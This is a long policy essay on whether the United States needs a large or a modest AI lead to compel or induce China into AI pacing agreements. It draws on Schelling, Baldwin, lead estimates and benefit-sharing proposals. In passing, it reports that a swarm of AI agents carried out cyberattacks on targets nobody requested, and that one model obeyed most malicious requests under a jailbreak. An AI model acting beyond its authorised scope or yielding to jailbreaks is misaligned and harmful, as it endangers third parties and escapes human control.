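# Forcing or inducing a rival to settle over AI, and how large a lead each requires

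## Threats, promises and what an AI lead is

American and Chinese companies build the most capable AI systems, and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military power. A state that is ahead may want a deal with its rival while the advantage lasts, such as a pacing agreement, in which states limit how fast they develop the most advanced AI.

Suppose the United States leads in AI and wants China to cap the size of its training runs and admit inspectors, but China is reluctant. Washington can threaten to cut off China's access to foreign chips or disable its data centres if it refuses the cap, offer it a share in what American AI produces if it accepts, or do both. China has nuclear weapons, so carrying out a threat against it could be ruinous. It is also building its own AI, so both threats and offers lose force as it catches up. The size and duration of the lead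 each approach needs depend on how threats and promises work and on what "ahead" means.

### Deterrence and compellence

Much of the vocabulary comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling and his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Its opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes taking a thing by force from making someone hand it over. Force can achieve only what requires no cooperation from the other side. An American strike on Chinese data centres would be force in this sense, and it would set Chinese AI back for as long as rebuilding took. A limit that China itself keeps would require Chinese officials to give orders, let inspectors in and go on doing so for years, so Washington would have to influence their choices. Schelling called the means of doing this the power to hurt, which works through damage that the victim expects and can avoid by giving way.

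The distinction affects how much a lead is worth. One country's army can block another's, but its power to hurt does little to reduce the other country's power to hurt. A rival can still devastate a state with better AI and stronger forces as long as the rival keeps its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike.

Schelling's next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, sorts threats by their purpose. Deterrence uses a threat to keep another state from starting something. Schelling proposed "compellence" for using a threat to make a state act, because "coercion" covers both and he found no better word. A demand to stop something already under way falls in between, but he wrote that it has "some of the character of a compellent threat" because someone has to interrupt a course of events.

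AI limits fall on both sides of this line. If Washington demands that China never train a model above some size that nobody has yet reached, it is asking China to keep refraining from something, whereas a demand that Chinese laboratories slow down would require them to change their behaviour. Because the laboratories are already at work, most limits that meaningfully constrained them would be at least partly compellent.

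### Why compelling is harder than deterring

A deterrer can set up a threat and wait, but a compeller has to act first. In Schelling's example, a driver who has parked across a road needs to do nothing more to block it, while a driver who wants the parked car moved must drive at it so fast that only the parked driver can prevent a crash. A compeller often has to start the punishment and continue until the other side complies, so it must choose a punishment it can itself bear for that long. A deterrent threat can be catastrophic because, if it works, it is never carried out. The same threat is poorly suited to compelling a rival, because nobody believes it until it is carried out, and by then the damage is done. This is a strong argument against threatening nuclear war to make a rival cap its training runs. It favours slow, cumulative pressure, of which Schelling's main example was blockade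 and the nearest AI equivalent is cutting off chips.

Compellence also needs a deadline, long enough that the victim can comply but short enough that it has to. With AI, the pressure must also work before the rival catches up. Schelling argued that when compliance means stopping an activity and never resuming it, the compeller needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat that it can renew. A laboratory that stops in March, for example, can start again in June. A six-month lead might therefore be enough to get an agreement signed but too short to keep it in force, unless the agreement preserves the lead or replaces it with something else, such as inspection.

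It can also be unclear where a demand ends. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" leaves open how far. Demanding "none at all" resolves this for spy flights over a country's territory, but not for support to insurgents, which is complex, badly defined and hard for outsiders to see. AI development looks more like support to insurgents, because chips, data, research and training all contribute to it and much of the work happens out of sight.

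Every threat also needs an assurance that the threatening state will not punish or exploit a rival that complies. In deterrence, the rival sees this assurance kept every day, because it holds back and is not attacked. In compellence, the rival must believe, before it concedes anything, that further demands will not follow. A state whose AI lead is still growing may find that assurance especially hard to make credible.

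Finally, giving in to a demand to change course is visible. A state that never attacks can say that it never meant to, but the Soviet Union could not pretend in 1962 that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. The threat therefore makes yielding harder. Schelling thought that American bombing could make North Vietnam more eager to comply but also make complying harder. One remedy he suggested was to keep demands private or a little vague, but this suits AI limits badly because inspectors need an explicit rule to check.

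Compellence can still succeed. In Schelling's account of the Cuban crisis, Washington knew exactly what it wanted, Moscow could do it quickly, and both could tell more or less whether it had been done. The naval quarantine also left the next decision to the Soviets, who had about two days to instruct their ships. A demand to halt one known training run at one known site might meet these conditions, but a demand for a general slowdown would fail most of them.

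### Promises, and how far they are Schelling's subject

Inducement means offering a benefit on condition that another state agrees to something. Treating inducement and compellence as the two main ways to use an AI lead goes beyond Schelling's contrast, which was between compellence and deterrence. He even described compellence as "inducing" an enemy's withdrawal, though he meant through pain. He wrote that both the penalty and the "proffered avoidance or reward" have to be credible, but he gives the reward little attention in that chapter. He discussed promises in his earlier book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). According to the political scientist David Baldwin, in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), Schelling concluded there that threats and promises are "names for different aspects of the same tactic".

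Baldwin thought this was a mistake. He defined a positive sanction as an actual or promised improvement on what the other side expected when the attempt to influence it began, and a negative sanction as a loss from the same baseline. A $100 bonus is therefore not a reward to someone who expected $200. He applied this test to Schelling's account of compellence, in which the punishment continues until the victim acts. Baldwin objected that an offer to stop hurting someone is not a threat in the ordinary sense. Offering to pull a thorn out of a man's foot, for example, is different from threatening to stick one in. The punishment lowers the victim's expectations, so the promise of relief then looks attractive.

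American chip controls show how the baseline affects the way a rival sees an offer. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that a US rule took effect on 19 November 2026 requiring licences for Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. If Washington offered to lift the rule in return for limits on AI, Chinese companies that had counted on those data centres would think they were getting back something taken from them. After several years without access, they might see the offer as a gift. In Baldwin's terms, withdrawing access would be a stick and offering to restore it would be a carrot, and the rival's memory of losing access would affect how it received the offer.

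Threats and promises also differ in when they burden the state that makes them. A threat is most burdensome when it fails, because the state must carry it out or back down, while a promise is most burdensome when it succeeds, because the state must then deliver the reward. Baldwin credits this point to *The Strategy of Conflict* and develops its consequences. Let *p* be the chance that the rival complies, assumed to be the same for a threat or a promise. Let *T* be the leader's loss from carrying out the threat, and *R* its loss from providing the reward. The threat then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*T* and the promise one of *pR*, so the threat has the lower expected loss only when *p* is greater than *T*/(*T* + *R*). If *T* were nineteen times *R*, the leader would have to be more than 95 percent sure of success before threatening made sense on this measure alone. Against a nuclear-armed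 rival, the ratio of *T* to *R* could be far higher.

The calculation even overstates the case for compellence, because it assumes that a successful threat brings no losses to the side making it. That holds for a deterrent threat that stays in reserve. But a compeller that has to apply pressure until the rival gives in takes losses throughout the campaign, even if it succeeds.

Baldwin offered several reasons why states use threats so often. Governments tend to overrate their chances of success, which is *p* in the formula. They also fear looking weak. When North Korea seized the American ship *Pueblo*, for example, it was "unthinkable" that President Johnson would offer to buy it back. But Baldwin suggested that threats also provoke resistance and leave a "scar effect", a reluctance to cooperate later, which would matter a good deal for an agreement that has to hold for years. He presented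 most of these claims as hypotheses drawn from psychology and logic, and did not test them on cases between states.

### How far ahead the United States is

A lead is how far one state's AI is ahead of another's, and a state can be ahead in some respects and behind in others. It may have more capable top models, more computing power, wider use of AI across its economy, or armed forces that use AI better. A military threat depends mainly on how well the armed forces use AI, while an offer depends on having something the rival cannot soon make for itself.

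The usual figures for the US lead count how many months ago the United States had a model as good as China's best one today. Using data through December 2025, the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one capability index, put the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The newest figure is a projection of up to nine months, which Ahmed (2026) gave in late November in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Consistent with that projection, sources told The Business Times that Z.AI's next flagship model was behind schedule, and that Moonshot AI expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its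 overseas computing power.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave a looser estimate in May 2026. Its paper *2028* (2026) put American systems "at least several months ahead" and called such estimates necessarily uncertain. Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with the Chinese laboratories and, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, was urging Washington to tighten export controls. Its estimate is still consistent with the one from Epoch, which has less at stake. The paper also gives a lead of 12 to 24 months, but as a goal for 2028 rather than a measurement.

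According to other reports from the same year, the US lead is almost gone. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-owned China Daily, puts it at about 3 percent.

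These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because a small percentage and a lag of many months can describe the same pair of models. On Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in late 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145, a difference of about 6 percent. Epoch also found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace the nine-point gap is seven or eight months of progress. Months are the better guide to a lead in time, because the percentage depends on where a test's scale begins, but they are not precise. Epoch's margin of error for Qwen3-Max alone ran from 140 to 153. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, points out that models arrive in jumps, so the lag depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the next American one above it, the next one below it, or a line fitted through them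 all. CAISI's comparison also covers only publicly released models. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April, so a gap between public models can miss part of the gap between laboratories.

For bargaining, the more useful quantity is catch-up time, which is how long the rival would need to reach the leader's present capability on its own. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, split Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. A laboratory that learns from American models can stay eight months behind them for years, but if it were cut off, it might need much longer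 than eight months to reach their present level. Today's lag therefore probably understates catch-up time, and how much depends on how well the United States can close those channels. One of The Business Times' sources blamed Z.AI's delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, which is some evidence that the channels matter.

The American lead in computing power is much larger, although the clearest totals come from Anthropic, an interested party. It cited an analysis in which Huawei's chip output for 2026 is 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured by total processing performance. It also cited a study in which the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. Neither figure measures what Chinese laboratories can use now. They have trained on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and on smuggled ones, and the rule of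 19 November is meant to close the overseas route.

More computing power does not always make a model much better, either. By Epoch's estimates, which it labels speculative, xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, and Grok 4 scored two points higher. Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains how a laboratory short of chips can make up ground through efficiency, though it still lacks the computing power for experiments, larger models and serving many users. Test scores therefore understate the value of chips when the number of AI systems at work matters as much as the quality of each.

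It is not clear that the United States leads in deployment. Chinese companies charge far less and publish most of their models for anyone to adapt. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on the sharing site Hugging Face. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to the Stanford index. Anthropic considers model capability the most important front of the competition, but concedes that China could overcome a deficit in capability by deploying slightly weaker systems faster. It also maintains that businesses have been slower to adopt China's open models than the leading closed ones.

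Military use is the hardest to observe, and the closest public measure is tests of hacking ability. These tests also show that a general ranking can be badly misleading. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead. British and American government testers then tried the model on cyber tasks, where it performed significantly below the most recent frontier models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A government weighing a threat would care more about the cyber result than the coding one.

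## The case for winning a commanding lead before settling

Some American advocates think Washington should build a much longer lead than it has today before negotiating seriously. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic called a lead over the Chinese Communist Party "a fundamental prerequisite" for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states, and said that talks on AI safety go best when the American advantage is large. If Washington closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped distillation, the company wrote, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead".

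The prerequisite is a lead in model capability, adoption at home and distribution abroad, but the paper sets no threshold below which bargaining fails. Anthropic considers a lead of 12 to 24 months attainable and "enormously advantageous". In its favourable scenario for 2028, China gets capabilities like those of that year's American models only in 2029 or 2030, and the gap is still growing. The United States would then have "significant leverage" to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. At the pace Epoch AI measured, a lead of 12 to 24 months would be 14 to 28 points on its index, compared with a gap of nine points in late 2025.

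Anthropic also thinks a long lead would make American AI safer, whatever China does. When competitors are close behind, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. The paper adds evidence that Chinese laboratories take less care. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation as of 2025, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to want China's cooperation on safety, but they aren't evidence that China would cooperate more readily with a country further ahead of it, a claim the paper makes with little support.

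### Two essays from 2024

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out an early version in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use the resulting advantage to gain military superiority, as a stick, and to offer a share of AI's benefits, as a carrot, to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest than continuing it. The coalition would therefore make its offer to third countries first, and the main rival would be among the last to accept.

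Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published *Situational Awareness* a few months earlier. The Chinese news site Guancha's *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026) describes it as a 165-page call for a new Manhattan Project to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, before China does. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage. He wanted Washington to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept common safety rules and limits on the technology's spread in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and an American promise not to interfere in its affairs. Within months of its publication, a commission that advises Congress on China also recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

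Aschenbrenner's deal depends on China believing it has lost, which requires a lead that both sides expect to last. Anthropic's 2026 paper, by contrast, warns that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line and describes "an ongoing contest for advantage" instead. That is probably more realistic, but it removes the moment when Aschenbrenner's offer was supposed to come. If nobody ever wins conclusively, Washington has to decide for itself when its lead is large enough to bargain with, and it has to keep that lead for as long as it wants the terms to hold.

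### From export controls to a settlement

Four things have to be true for the plan to work. Washington must be able to widen its lead in AI models, and that lead must turn into military and economic power. China's leaders must recognise that power and then prefer settling to resisting.

Export controls can widen the US lead without China's cooperation, so on their own they are closer to what Schelling called force than to a threat or an offer. They become a threat or an offer only when Washington makes tightening or relaxing them depend on what China agrees to.

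Amodei has consistently argued for export controls on chips. In a Wall Street Journal article with the former White House official Matt Pottinger, he urged the incoming Trump administration to use strong controls to establish "a historic advantage" (Amodei, 2025). Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, also made access to advanced chips the main point of his Senate testimony (Chhabra, 2025). The reasoning is that an advantage in chips compounds, because a laboratory with more of them can run more experiments, find more efficient methods and use its own models to speed up the next round of research. The analysis Anthropic cites projects that Huawei's chip output will halve relative to Nvidia's in 2027, to 2 percent.

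Distillation also affects the size of the lead. Seth reported that in July 2026 Chhabra put the lead at six to nine months and said it could have been "a year to 18 months" if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. If that is right, stopping distillation early enough would by itself have brought the lead into the lower half of Anthropic's target. But the estimate comes from a company with a stake in the issue, and nobody can observe what the lead would have been without distillation.

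There is also good reason to doubt that a two-year lead would hold. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the big companies in both countries stay within about a year of each other because they keep learning from each other. Some of this is theft, but companies also read each other's papers, query each other's models and hire each other's researchers. A government could crack down to lengthen its lead, for example by moving researchers to a secure base and taking away their phones, but a severe crackdown would also slow its own side's progress, which the lead depends on.

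Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) gives the fullest account of how a lead in AI could turn into power. He imagines powerful AI as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre, with ten million each available for military strategy, making drones, weapons research, intelligence and so on. He writes that a nation with such AI facing one three years behind "could be the equivalent" of Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Anthropic's paper adds that a government could deploy new drone-swarm or hacking capabilities "in weeks, not years", and that better AI would speed up research on chips, materials and biotechnology.

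Three years is longer than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. The comparison is an illustration rather than an estimate, and Amodei does not explain how much of the advantage would remain at 18 months.

The sharpest criticism of this step came in September 2026, after Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He warned that a Chinese lead could put China in a position to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replied in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) that this was "more asserted than demonstrated". Drones need minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and military units that know how to use them, and a higher benchmark score supplies none of these. Bauschard asked what specific thing one side could do that the other could not counter, whether it would work at scale, and whether it would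 outlast the next model release. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly complains that the advantages China was supposed to gain from getting there first were left "unspecified".

Amodei's June essay and Anthropic's May paper come closest to answering Bauschard's criticism, though both were written before it. They name the ways models could lead to power, and Anthropic concedes that model intelligence alone is not enough, but neither text estimates how much power a given lead would produce. The step from better models to power is most convincing for hacking, where the product is software and needs no factory. With access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and an attacker with the same model could have searched for such bugs to exploit. The case is weaker for drones, because China's manufacturing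 strength could offset weaker models. Even a large conventional advantage would leave open whether AI can defeat nuclear forces.

Some people in China clearly see the American lead in AI. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by writing that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Executives at Chinese laboratories have also said they expect to fall further behind because they lack chips.

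But American companies' claims may not persuade Beijing. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen researcher who used to work with Amodei. Liu argued that technology companies have strong incentives to exaggerate AI's power and danger, because a company that seems decisive for national security becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, finds that political analysts in Beijing generally explain American behaviour through balance sheets and polls, and underrate how sincerely Americans hold these beliefs. If China's leaders dismiss warnings about a decisive lead as salesmanship, Washington gains no leverage from the lead until it demonstrates what its systems can do.

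**Getting the rival to accept.** In his June essay, Amodei combined an offer with a threat. He wanted joining the democratic coalition to become steadily more attractive and staying outside it less attractive. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, defend each other and spread AI's economic benefits faster. Outsiders would get no chips and would face a better-armed coalition, though the threat is mostly one of exclusion. Anthropic's paper likewise describes an overwhelming American advantage as "a powerful deterrent to aggression", but an advantage large enough to deter an attack may still be too small to compel a slowdown.

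The offer is strongest for third countries and weakest for China. Amodei would require members to reject AI-powered repression, and Anthropic accuses the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. The Party would have to change how it governs to join. Aschenbrenner's version, which included a promise not to interfere, required less. Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join, but he wants the coalition to "contain and outcompete" any regimes that refuse. If China refused, the result seems closer to a long rivalry than a settlement.

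### Slowing down without giving up the lead

By September 2026 Amodei had come to think that AI was advancing too fast for anyone to make it safe. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Coordination with China was the third step, though he said the steps did not have to happen strictly in order.

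Amodei kept the two central parts of the older argument, the fear of a Chinese lead and the demand for export controls. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay called on Washington to refuse China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. He expected such measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, the period when he thought AI would matter most geopolitically.

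The proposed use of the lead changed to buying time for safety work. As Bauschard reports the argument, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects could overtake them. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. A lead of six to nine months would not allow that much delay, but 12 to 24 months roughly would. However, the same months cannot also serve as leverage. If American companies use a year of their lead for safety work while China keeps going, their lead will be a year shorter when they negotiate. Amodei's plan avoids this only if export controls widen the gap as fast as American caution narrows it, or if China slows down too.

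Amodei also stopped treating agreement with China as something to follow victory. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes him as writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he restated the third step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He still insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In a footnote, he praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This counts a little against the idea that a commanding lead is a prerequisite, since the two governments were moving towards some cooperation while the United States was well short of a 12-month lead. However, a hotline would commit China to far less than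 a cap on training checked by inspectors.

Keeping export controls in place also rules out the most obvious American concession. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute made this point to the Associated Press, asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power. The best remaining offer may be American restraint. A rival afraid of being left behind would place some value on a promise that the leader will slow down too, but that differs from the shared abundance offered in the 2024 essays.

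### The response in China

Chinese officials and state media rejected Amodei's September essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, but also said all parties should work together on AI. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (2026) reports that the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the paper it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University saw a commercial motive, because Chinese open models compete with Anthropic's.

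Public statements like these are weak evidence of what China's leaders would do if they were two years behind, because a government that expected to bargain later would still have good reason to call the demand illegitimate now. Xiang's objection is harder to dismiss. Advocates of a commanding lead see no contradiction, because they expect the lead to produce cooperation. But their plan asks China to trust a country that is trying to weaken it, and the 2028 paper does not explain what would reassure Beijing once it had agreed.

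Chinese engineers' reaction may be a better guide than the official reaction because it was unsolicited. Zhang describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that spread widely in September. Liu wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI, and that Anthropic controlling it would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He gave this as a reason he had stayed at DeepSeek. Online comments were overwhelmingly supportive, and several prominent Chinese outlets covered the post sympathetically. One viral post cannot show what most Chinese researchers think, but it does show that the prospect of a permanent American lead can make a rival's engineers work harder to close it.

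## The case for buying agreement with a modest lead

Other writers think the leader can trade for an agreement instead of waiting until it is far ahead. On this view, the United States only has to offer China something it wants and cannot quickly get elsewhere, in return for limits on Chinese AI, and this does not require the ability to defeat China. A lead of several months might be enough if it gave the United States, for example, a model that finds security flaws no Chinese model can find.

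The idea of buying agreement draws heavily on plans for winning over countries that build no frontier AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, presents benefit sharing mainly as a reason for such countries to sign. Using benefit sharing to win over a nuclear-armed rival is more ambitious, and fewer writers have worked out how that would happen.

### Who would pay whom, and for what

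O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed an early version of this approach, a club of countries modelled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology alongside controls on it. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and keep dangerous systems and advanced chips away from non-members. The benefits would go mainly to members in the Global South, to compensate them for accepting the rules. These countries could choose among subsidised use of frontier models, computing power to run them, training and cash. Members could expel a country that broke the rules and cut it off from frontier chips, so the plan contains a threat as well as an offer. O'Keefe left open whether China could join, but thought the plan would be "seriously weakened" if China stayed out and learned to make its own advanced chips.

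Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, considered what else Washington could buy with such benefits, including a lead secure enough for American developers to slow down for safety work. Washington might give a competitor AI models built for narrow, defensive tasks. In return, the competitor would commit to stop certain high-risk AI development and not to steal the weights of American models, the numbers that make up a trained system. Allies such as Taiwan would get protection and money in return for securing the chip supply and tightening export controls. The two deals conflict, because tighter export controls would put more pressure on the competitor Washington is trying to win over.

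In 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a long survey, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues). The paper is mostly about poorer countries, but it also gives the central argument for paying a rival, which is that sharing makes "losing" a race seem less bad. If the promise is credible, a state may do better by cutting its own AI spending and taking the benefits than by gambling on coming first. For competitor states, however, the paper describes a United States that has already gained "an extremely dominant position" and shares a little to reassure the others. That scenario is closer to Aschenbrenner's plan than to a deal made from a modest lead.

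The clearest argument for dealing with China early comes from Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*. They expected China to build very powerful AI whatever Washington did. Export controls were "only postponing the inevitable", and a tenfold increase in computing power yields much less than a tenfold improvement in performance, so the United States could not keep its lead just by spending more. They wanted a deal before Beijing fully mobilised its industry for AI. Their offer to China is mostly reassurance that Washington does not mean to use AI to destabilise the Communist Party's rule. Both countries would also accept safety limits that each could verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power. Neither would have to give the other money or technology, apart from some lessons about safety. In Baldwin's terms, the reassurance still counts as a reward if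 Beijing currently expects American AI to threaten it.

*Before parity*, an essay written after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and ahead of that May's summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, proposed a more specific offer. Anthropic's engineers would test the software of a negotiated list of important Chinese companies for flaws, with a cap on use of the model, and China would show restraint in return. The essay cites an estimate from Anthropic's founder that others would match Mythos within six to twelve months, so the offer would come from a modest lead. Its author doubted that the two countries could talk credibly about governing AI until China had comparable capabilities, and meant the offer to provide some stability until then.

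### What a leader could offer

Most of the examples below come from Justen.

| Offer | Examples | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Money and resources | Cash, a share of AI profits, electricity grids, disaster insurance | Not what it has already paid |
| Monitored access to current models | Use over the internet, with filters, logs and limits on speed | Yes, at any time |
| Older or narrower models | Models one to three generations old, or built only for tasks such as health care | Only if they run on the leader's servers |
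| Defensive technology | Help with cybersecurity, missile defence or protection against bioweapons | Mostly not, once the recipient has it |
| Security guarantees | Protection in a war, a promise not to build certain offensive systems | Yes, and the recipient may find out too late |
| Seats in decisions | Adding tests for American models, advising on their release, a veto | Easily if the seat is advisory, less easily if it carries a veto |

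Some of these offers would appeal to most countries but not to China. With an American lead of seven to nine months, an American model from eight months ago is roughly as good as China's best, so older models are worth little to Beijing. Access to current models would be more attractive. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were officially unavailable in China in January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, and Chinese companies have worked to distil American models.

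Computing power is the other obvious thing to sell. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares letting Chinese companies rent computing power through the big American cloud providers with enforcing strict controls. It estimates that with renting, the United States has at most seven times as much computing power as Chinese companies can use, in 2027, compared with twelve times under strict controls. By 2030, if Chinese chip production goes well, the American advantage is threefold with renting and fivefold under strict controls. If production goes badly, it is fivefold with renting and seventeenfold under strict controls. So renting would reduce the American lead most when China's chip industry is struggling, which is also when China would most want to rent.

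### Benefit sharing and power sharing

Justen distinguishes benefit sharing, which largely preserves the balance of power between giver and recipient, from power sharing, which changes it. Monitored use of a model is a benefit, while handing over the model's weights, offensive military technology or a veto over the next system transfers power. The line is blurry, since a payment can also start to look like power sharing if it is large enough and the giver cannot take it back.

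Benefits might be enough to secure a modest request, such as reporting accidents. Justen doubts that they would be enough to get China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China could honour the deal, see the United States break it, and have "little to show for its costly commitment". As long as Chinese laboratories keep working near the frontier, China can replace American models if it loses access to them, and it can threaten to leave the deal. If it gave up its AI programme, it would depend on American goodwill for the technology and have little left to bargain with.

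Washington has already shown that it can easily withdraw access to AI. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) reports that it briefly curbed foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which Jacob Helberg, an American official, explained as a way to keep infrastructure safe. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, worry that sharing can leave poorer countries dependent on the giver. A rival that expects conflict with the giver has even more reason to worry about becoming dependent.

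Some proposals would give the rival something harder to take away. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices attached to AI chips that could check or enforce rules on how the chips are used. A leader could place a copy of its model on another state's devices, where that state could run it privately and the leader could not withdraw it. States could also hold vetoes over each other's AI development. They would rarely use them, but the vetoes would give those behind leverage to make the leader slow down or share more. Another option is to move all frontier development into one international project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and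 dangerous research.

All of these offers would reduce the leader's lead, and a leader that believes it is winning may refuse to make them. But smaller offers may fail. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues similarly concluded from the early nuclear age that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

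The United States should have to offer China less if the limits bind both countries. Under a shared cap on training, China would keep its laboratories and its ability to leave the agreement, so it would need less protection against American bad faith. This is an important reason why Brundage and Werner's deal seems to require a smaller offer than one in which China stops and the United States carries on.

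### Why a modest lead might be enough

The American offer might not have to be enormous. Let *L* be what China would lose by limiting its AI, *S* what it would gain in safety because the United States accepted limits too, and *B* the offer's value to China. China does better by accepting when *B* + *S* is greater than *L*, whether or not the United States could win a war. If *L* were 10 and *S* were 8, the offer would only have to be worth slightly more than 2.

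A threat could in principle close the same gap if it made refusal worse for China by a little more than 2. But a threat gives China a reason to retaliate, and the humiliation of giving in adds to *L*. The United States might need an advantage that survives Chinese retaliation before it could safely carry out the threat, while it needs only something scarce to make the offer.

How large the offer must be depends heavily on *S*. If China's leaders think the danger from AI is small, or that they can manage it alone, the offer has to make up for nearly all of what they would lose by agreeing.

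*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) supports part of this reasoning with a model of a leading and a lagging state deciding whether to race to superintelligence. In the model, a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, because both sides will pause even when the expected harm from losing control of AI is lower. Sharing benefits can shrink that advantage, since the loser gets some of them. States in the model also race more when they are sure superintelligence is possible, so buying agreement may require larger benefits as AI improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a state's own racing can convince its opponent that racing is worthwhile. A state that holds back can instead promise extra benefits for cooperating, which would be hard to reconcile with an all-out effort to win.

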